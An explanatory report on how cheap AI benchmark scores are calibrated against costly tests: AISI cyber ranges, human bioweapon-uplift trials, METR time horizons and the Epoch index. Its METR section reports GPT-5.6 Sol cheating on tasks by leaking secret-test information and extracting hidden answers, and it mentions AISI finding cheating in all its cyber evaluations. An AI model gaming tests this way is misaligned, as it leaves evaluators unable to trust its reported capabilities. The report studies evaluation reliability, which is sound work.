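| Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to GPT-5.3-Codex | 16 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% success on expert-level tasks | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
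| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Solved the six longest tasks every time | Newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved five of the six longest tasks every time | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to the older Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 |

The narrow results aren't all on the same scale, because AISI used different sets of tasks and different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI often limits models to 2.5 million tokens per narrow task to keep results comparable over time, but it allows up to 100 million on the range.

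### Would narrow scores have predicted the first completions?

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares Mythos Preview with eight earlier models on The Last Ones. None of the earlier models finished it, so if evaluators had fitted a relation between narrow scores and their completion rates, it would have predicted zero for every new model, however high its narrow score. The average number of steps completed is better to predict because it varied among the earlier models. But evaluators would still have had to extrapolate from models that got no more than halfway on average.

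Average scores on the narrow tasks showed little sign of a jump. AISI describes "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. The trade publication UC Today noted that Mythos Preview solved more than 85 percent of the apprentice-level tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The longest narrow tasks gave a clearer warning. AISI uses its narrow tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take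 12, so evaluators could tell that the two models had reached the top of the scale but not whether they could complete a 20-hour attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise suggests that models may soon solve nearly all capture-the-flag tasks, and calls for tests with active defenders.

Small differences between high scores on a narrow test can become large differences in the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent gets one try at each of the 32 steps and is equally likely to succeed at each.

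| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 98 percent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3 to 52 percent. A straight line fitted to weaker models would miss most of that increase. Real attacks are less regular, because agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

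For the open-weight models, the narrow-task scores overstated performance on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. If these differences are real, they violate Prentice's condition, because models with similar narrow-task scores got different range results. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

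There are too few models and attempts to tell how large such errors usually are. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate of 26 to 88 percent, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. Opus 4.6's ten failures don't rule out a true success rate of 25 percent. A few clear counterexamples would show that narrow scores can mislead, but establishing a low miss rate would take many more models that the narrow tasks had cleared. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the scores may be too high.

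Automation could at least increase the number of ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that combines test environments, each with a single security flaw, into multi-step ranges. The system produced 1,148 ranges based on 287 chains of attack. Tests on them showed a substantial gap between agents' ability to break into a first machine and their ability to keep advancing through a network, which narrow tasks would mostly miss.

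### The Zero Energy range

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

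AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026, but progress still outpaced them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

Short tasks showed a much smaller difference between the models. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100 and 85 percent, and on evading detection their scores were nearly equal. Irregular's tasks are separate from AISI's narrow tasks, but a developer who saw only these scores would hardly have expected one model to solve Zero Energy every time and the other never to solve it.

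The attack's length may be part of the explanation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's usual limit for a narrow task. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, so a relation fitted to results from those ranges would not have included any data on it.

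A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, so the test doesn't show that the Astra models could have entered the network on their own. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still fair if that model had the same advantage. The network also had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test models from starting points both outside and inside it. Evaluators won't be able to combine the existing Astra results with results from the corrected range in one calibration set, so AISI would need to rerun the Astra models to include them.

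## Human trials of biological uplift as the costly test

A model can attack a cyber range unattended, but testing whether it helps novices with biology requires novice participants. Written tests are a cheaper alternative, and the two most relevant here are the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench. VCT tests whether a model knows how to solve problems in virology experiments, and ProtocolQA tests whether it can identify what is wrong with a laboratory procedure.

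Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts model scores on public multiple-choice biology tests, including ProtocolQA. Models mostly scored below experts in early 2023, but soon passed them and came close to perfect scores on most of the tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was harder to saturate, but according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the leading reasoning model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it in 2025.

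If these scores showed how much models help people, human trials should have found large and growing gains. Some did and some didn't, and most tested models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unnamed model before its release. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a trial with models from 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues list the older trials and several of Anthropic's.

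| Models tested | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available in summer 2023 | RAND: 15 teams planned a biological attack | Uplift ratio 0.94, not significant |
| Available by January 2024 | OpenAI: 100 people did research tasks related to biological threats | 1.15, not significant |
| A version of Claude from 2024 or earlier | Anthropic: 8 people did basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (first half of 2025) | Anthropic: small groups drafted plans to acquire a bioweapon | 1.5 to 2.5 |
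| Several developers' models from mid-2025 | Hong and colleagues: 153 novices worked in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without models |
| Several developers' models from mid-2025 | *LLM Novice Uplift*: 57 novices worked at a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic: reconstructing a virus | 1.32 to 1.97 |
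| Unnamed, results published July 2026 | Gupta and colleagues: 139 people drafted biological attack plans | No material uplift |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic: a virology task | 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures per participant |

### What the laboratory trial measured

Hong and colleagues gave participants five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method for each task and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main endpoint was success in three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

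All 153 participants could search the internet and watch videos, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models for their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of DNA-assembly problems, so the trial tested models that were already good at the cheap tests.

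Four people with models completed all three tasks, and so did five people without them. Other ways of measuring success favoured the models.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
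| Success in a typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The brackets give 95 percent intervals. Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers fitted a statistical model after the trial to produce the pooled estimate. It combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. Under this model, there is an 86 percent probability that the AI models help at least a little with a typical task, and a gain of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

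Someone assembling a calibration set could therefore enter 0.79, 1.25 or 1.42 for the same models in the same trial. The ratio for completing all three tasks measures the outcome closest to the danger, but it depends on nine people. The cell-growing ratio is more precise, but growing cells is only one step towards making a virus.

The definition of success also affected the result. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, the researchers cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure. The change was reasonable because the materials they supplied had made the original target unrealistic, but a different target could have changed how many people counted as successful.

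### What the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent.

With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A 95 percent chance would have required about seven times as many people, or roughly 550 in each group.

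But the trial was large enough to detect the uplift ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example. At that ratio, the completion rate with models would be 33 percent, and a trial with fewer than 50 people per group would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed in these conditions, but weak evidence against a doubling.

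### The same generation of models on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift* tested many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and found much larger gains. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds but little experience of biology, did longer problems and programming tasks, and most did only one.

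Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, an uplift ratio of about 3.5. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate" (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, so comparing it with the uplift ratios from other trials would overstate the gain.

The gain also varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
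| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

On the VCT, novices with models even beat the experts, who scored 22.2 percent without models. On the long virology problem, the models gave no measurable help. The researchers suspect this is because they gave everyone the paper the problem came from, so nobody had to search for it. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. But if their explanation is right, uplift can disappear when the control group has a better source, even though the model is just as capable.

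Models from mid-2025 thus have an uplift ratio of 5.4 on an exam and 0.79 in a laboratory. An exam score can't predict "biological uplift" in general, because the amount of uplift depends on the task. Evaluators have to calibrate against the specific task they care about.

### Why exam scores did not carry over to the laboratory

The most obvious explanation is that biology requires hands-on skills that the VCT and ProtocolQA don't test, such as keeping a cell culture sterile or recognising healthy cells under a microscope. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show these skills better than text can describe them.

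Lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes manual skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, whether or not they had Claude. Eight people are too few to measure uplift, but the company took their success as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many had thought.

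DNA assembly was harder, and models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

Novices may also get less out of a model than the experts who write exam questions for it. The experts use precise technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

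The computer-based study allows a more direct check because it also tested models without a human. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using models scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. But on the biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, the best model alone scored 21.1 percent and novices using models scored 27.8 percent. Because the novices lowered the score on some tests and raised it on another, evaluators can't estimate how novices using a model will score by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's own score.

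It isn't clear that practice would close the gap. Participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

A calibration can become outdated even if the models stay the same, because users' skill can change. Hong and colleagues expect novices to become better at getting help from models as they grow more familiar with them. A repeat of the trial in 2027 with the same mid-2025 models could therefore produce a different uplift ratio, even though the models' exam scores would be unchanged.

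### Two uplift ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's planning trials come closer to a calibration set, because the company has run similar trials on successive models. Participants draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. Experts then grade the plans against a list of necessary steps.

Anthropic reports that people with access to Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical mistakes. It also calls such trials imperfect proxies, since a written plan doesn't require anyone to obtain materials or work in a laboratory.

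The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that these uplift ratios aren't stable enough to serve as anchors. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists two ratios for the model, a statistically significant 2.1 from its own system card and a non-significant 1.5 from the later system card for Claude 4.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days. In at least one trial, novices with the model did better than novices without it, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. The company found uplift in some of its evaluations but not in others, so a single figure of 2.1 doesn't show that some results in the first system card disagreed.

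For the later trial, Vaccaro and colleagues list the sample size as not provided. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which cites the same pages of the Claude 4 system card, reports groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors and graded by Deloitte. Evaluators should check the system cards before using any ratio from the table.

With groups this small, chance alone could explain the difference. Suppose nine people without the model average 25 percent and nine with it average 45 percent, a ratio of 1.8. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points around those averages, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.0 to 3.3, and both 1.5 and 2.1 are well inside it. The change from "significant" to "not significant" also means little, since a small shift in the scores can cause it.

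The control group may also have done better in the second trial. If people with the model average 50 percent in both trials, the ratio is 2.1 when the control group averages 24 percent and 1.5 when it averages 33 percent. More experienced recruits or better search tools could account for that nine-point difference. Stricter graders or a different list of necessary steps could also change the ratio, because subtracting the same number of points from both groups raises it.

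Part of the problem is using a ratio. According to a comment on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Anthropic instead set a threshold on the score, deciding in advance that an average of 80 percent in the group with the model would indicate a dangerous level of capability. A control group that happens to do badly can't raise that score, although different graders still could. Reporting both groups' scores would let others see whether a higher ratio comes from a better model or a weaker control group.

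### Three points from the virus-reconstruction trials

Vaccaro and colleagues also list a series that looks more orderly. On a task about reconstructing a virus, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio rises with each newer model, as it should if better models give more help.

To see how much an evaluator could learn from this, suppose the three models had scored 40, 50 and 60 percent on an exam. The best-fitting line would be U = 0.08 + 0.0325 × score, which would account for 91 percent of the variation in the ratios. It would predict a ratio of 2.35 for a new model that scores 70 percent.

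The fit looks good, but the prediction interval runs from −1.0, which is impossible, to 5.7, which would be alarming. It is this wide because a line has two unknowns, so three models leave only one spare data point for estimating how far models deviate from the line. The t multiplier is therefore 12.7, compared with 3.18 for a line fitted to five models.

Three points also cannot establish that the relation is a straight line. The ratio rose by 0.50 between the first two models and by 0.15 between the next two. Progress may have slowed, participants may have been approaching the maximum score, or the difference may be noise. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for the next model.

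The errors may also be linked, because the three ratios might share one control group. The table gives neither the design nor the sample size. If that group scored unusually low, all three ratios would be too high. For example, if its true average were a fifth higher than measured, they would fall to 1.10, 1.52 and 1.64. The upward trend would remain, but every forecast would be too high.

### Expert-level advice without measurable uplift

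Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, avoided the problem of tiny groups by recruiting 527 people. The participants drafted plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a model from the start, some never had one, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

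The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the subject. This comparison is useful for calibration because the quality of advice is easier to measure than uplift.

| Weapon type | Advice rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
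| Biological | 19% | No |

Gupta and colleagues set a threshold of 10 percent for expert-level advice, and the model exceeded it for all four weapon types. As a cheap test for uplift, this threshold would have produced three false alarms and one correct warning. Raising it to 50 percent would have removed two of the false alarms, but no threshold could reliably separate chemical from radiological weapons because their percentages were almost equal.

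However, "no material uplift" in biology doesn't mean that the model gave no help, because the study's definition of uplift is demanding. At least one measure of plan quality had to improve by at least a tenth of its scale, and the improvement had to remain significant after a strict correction for testing many measures. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. A correction this strict can hide a real gain, and a model that helped only with new plans wouldn't meet the definition, however much it helped.

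The revised plans also lack a proper comparison, because nobody revised a plan for a second day using only the internet. The extra time alone could have improved the plans, which would make uplift look larger than it was. This can't explain why the study found no uplift in biology, but it makes the positive finding for radiological weapons somewhat less certain.

Nobody outside the project can add the result to a calibration set, because the paper doesn't name the model and readers therefore can't look up its exam scores. The result also describes a version the public never had, because the developer trained the model further to reduce the risk before releasing it more widely. Experts judged only written plans, which nobody carried out.

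### The first results with models from 2026

*Section 2* reports exam scores and trial results for two models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent on the VCT and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent, compared with an expert baseline of 22.1 percent. In a virology trial, participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

The model that did better on the exam also did better in the trial. But users of a model that scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT still had more than six critical failures each. An evaluator who treated "better than experts" as the danger level would have flagged both models as dangerous, and others a year earlier.

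A straight line through the two results falls by about 0.25 failures for each additional point on the VCT and reaches zero at a score of 74 percent. Two points are not enough to estimate the line's error, and the last few failures may be much harder to remove than the first.

The control group's score also limits how high an uplift ratio can go. In this trial the control group averaged 27 percent, so even a perfect score with a model would give a ratio of only 3.7, and no model could reach a developer's threshold of 5. The highest average, 68 percent for an agentic use of Mythos Preview, was 2.5 times the control group's.

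No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to be public yet. The only large laboratory trial is still the one by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, and they caution against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

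## Scales that reuse earlier measurements for every new model

For software tasks, METR tests people and models separately so that its human results don't go out of date. It times skilled people on a task, then gives the same task to each new model. Timing people is the costly part, but METR has to do it only once per task.

Epoch AI instead reuses earlier models' benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different benchmarks on a single scale, so anyone can compare a new model with one from years ago. Both methods avoid running a new human trial for each model, but they depend on the old measurements staying comparable with the new ones.

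### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
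2. A new model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model, using the human times as the anchor rather than results from earlier models.

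According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

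The test's roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR measured a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve of success against task length. From 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes is 3.42 doublings, and the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall from 1.39 to 0 over that range. They therefore fall by 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41 per doubling.

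A 16-hour task is another 1.73 doublings longer, so its log-odds are about −0.7, which corresponds to a 33 percent chance of success.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success from the formula |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

The formula gives a result for any task length, but METR can check it only at lengths where it has tasks. Just five of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes over 30 hours. If a model could solve a third of all 16-hour tasks, it would have about a one in eight chance of solving none of those five, and about a one in five chance of solving three or more. Running each task more often wouldn't help much if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

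### Human times become guesses for the longest tasks

The anchor is also weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26.

These times are imprecise. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that 80 percent of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task listed at 16 hours might take four. The longest times are especially likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would make the strongest models' 50 percent horizons too high.

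Easy tasks can distort the result too. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real results include a few failures on tasks where the formula predicts almost certain success. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

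METR tried several other reasonable analyses of the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR thinks Opus 4.6's high scores on the public tasks were legitimate, and Anthropic said the model hadn't trained on them, although the fall on private tasks looks like a sign that it had. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems that require an optimised solution. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at these, and a few tasks can move the horizon by hours.

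*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Nearly all the alternative analyses fall inside that interval, so METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

The interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours, so a developer could not have been confident that the model was unable to do a week's work (40 hours), even though the best estimate was less than a third of that.

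### How revisions changed the old scores

Time Horizon 1.1, the January revision, added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53. It raised some horizons and lowered others.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
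| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models hadn't changed. METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a small share to new software for running the tests. Because horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days on the new suite and every 165 days on the old one.

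A calibration fitted to estimates from the old suite can't simply take estimates from the new one as inputs. If evaluators had paired GPT-5's old estimate of 138 minutes with its result on a costlier evaluation, then entered the new estimate of 214 minutes, their forecast would have changed even though the model hadn't. They would have to refit the calibration on the new suite, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed major changes to their harness.

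METR revised the numbers again on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected weaker models less. The penalty had mattered little while METR had many tasks that no model could do.

### Is the trend more reliable than the individual scores?

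An error that changes all human times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If people actually needed half the recorded time for every task, every model's horizon would halve, but the horizons would still double at the same rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and their intervals widened by 14 percent. But METR's correction for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

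An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and progress would look slower.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different gains in ability at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

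Fithian's result also makes the worked example less reliable, because Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes is close to the end of this flat stretch. A small change in the model's success rate could move that horizon a long way. METR found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, so the 0.41 is uncertain too.

In a January note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). The trend is good evidence that models have improved quickly at this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular model can do a 16-hour task.

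### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month after describing the January release, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. METR now warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it also had to decide how to score a model that often cheated.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

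| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. If a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't, which is the more dangerous assumption for someone trying to avoid a miss. Discarding such attempts avoids the assumption but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which METR needs most.

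Counting cheating as success exaggerates the model's ability to do the intended work. In a cybersecurity evaluation, though, the exploits are evidence of skill. How to score cheating depends on the danger the evaluator is worried about, so one published horizon can't suit every purpose.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Both are reasonable evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but the trend would be of little use for spotting a model that departed from it.

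### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The ECI has no human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind it, estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models together, from the models' scores. It uses an item response formula with the same shape as METR's curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Adding ten to every C and every D would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit by convention.

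Two benchmarks don't need to share any questions as long as some models took both. In this invented example, a is 1 for both benchmarks:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

On the old benchmark, the log-odds are 0 for A and 2 for B, so B is two units above A in capability. On the new one, they are −1 for B and 1 for C, so C is two units above B and four above A. The formula predicts that C would score 98 percent on the old benchmark, though nobody has tested C on it.

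This calculation works only because the example fixes a in advance. If a were 0.5 on the new benchmark, the same scores would put C four units above B instead of two. Model B's scores alone aren't enough to determine a. Estimating both the new benchmark's difficulty and its slope requires scores on both benchmarks from at least two models of different ability.

Errors accumulate as the chain gets longer. If each link has an independent error of 0.3 units, nine links typically have a combined error of 0.9. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 2.7. This could happen if developers train their models on well-known benchmarks. Model B's score on the old benchmark would then be too high, and the error would carry over to C, whose position depends on B's. The same thing could happen each time a new benchmark replaced an old one. Having many models in common between benchmarks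 averages out independent errors, but not an error that all those models share.

New data can also change old scores. Suppose a rerun of model B on the old benchmark gives 92 percent instead of 88. B's estimated capability rises from 2.0 to about 2.4, and C's rises from 4.0 to 4.4, although nobody has retested C. A developer with an indicative threshold of 4.2 would have cleared C before the update and would flag it afterwards. METR's horizons don't have this particular problem, because METR fits each model separately.

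To avoid mixing editions, evaluators who calibrate against the ECI would have to take all scores from one edition and refit the relation when they adopt a later one.

The index is most useful for comparing models over long periods, since individual benchmarks soon become too easy. Estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates or computing power. Epoch AI's paper suggests that if this line suddenly steepened, it could show that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

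METR has since used a version of the index this way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, and found that they had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress near the top of the scale as lower down. The formula guarantees this only if its S-shaped curve is right, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that a similar assumption failed for time horizons.

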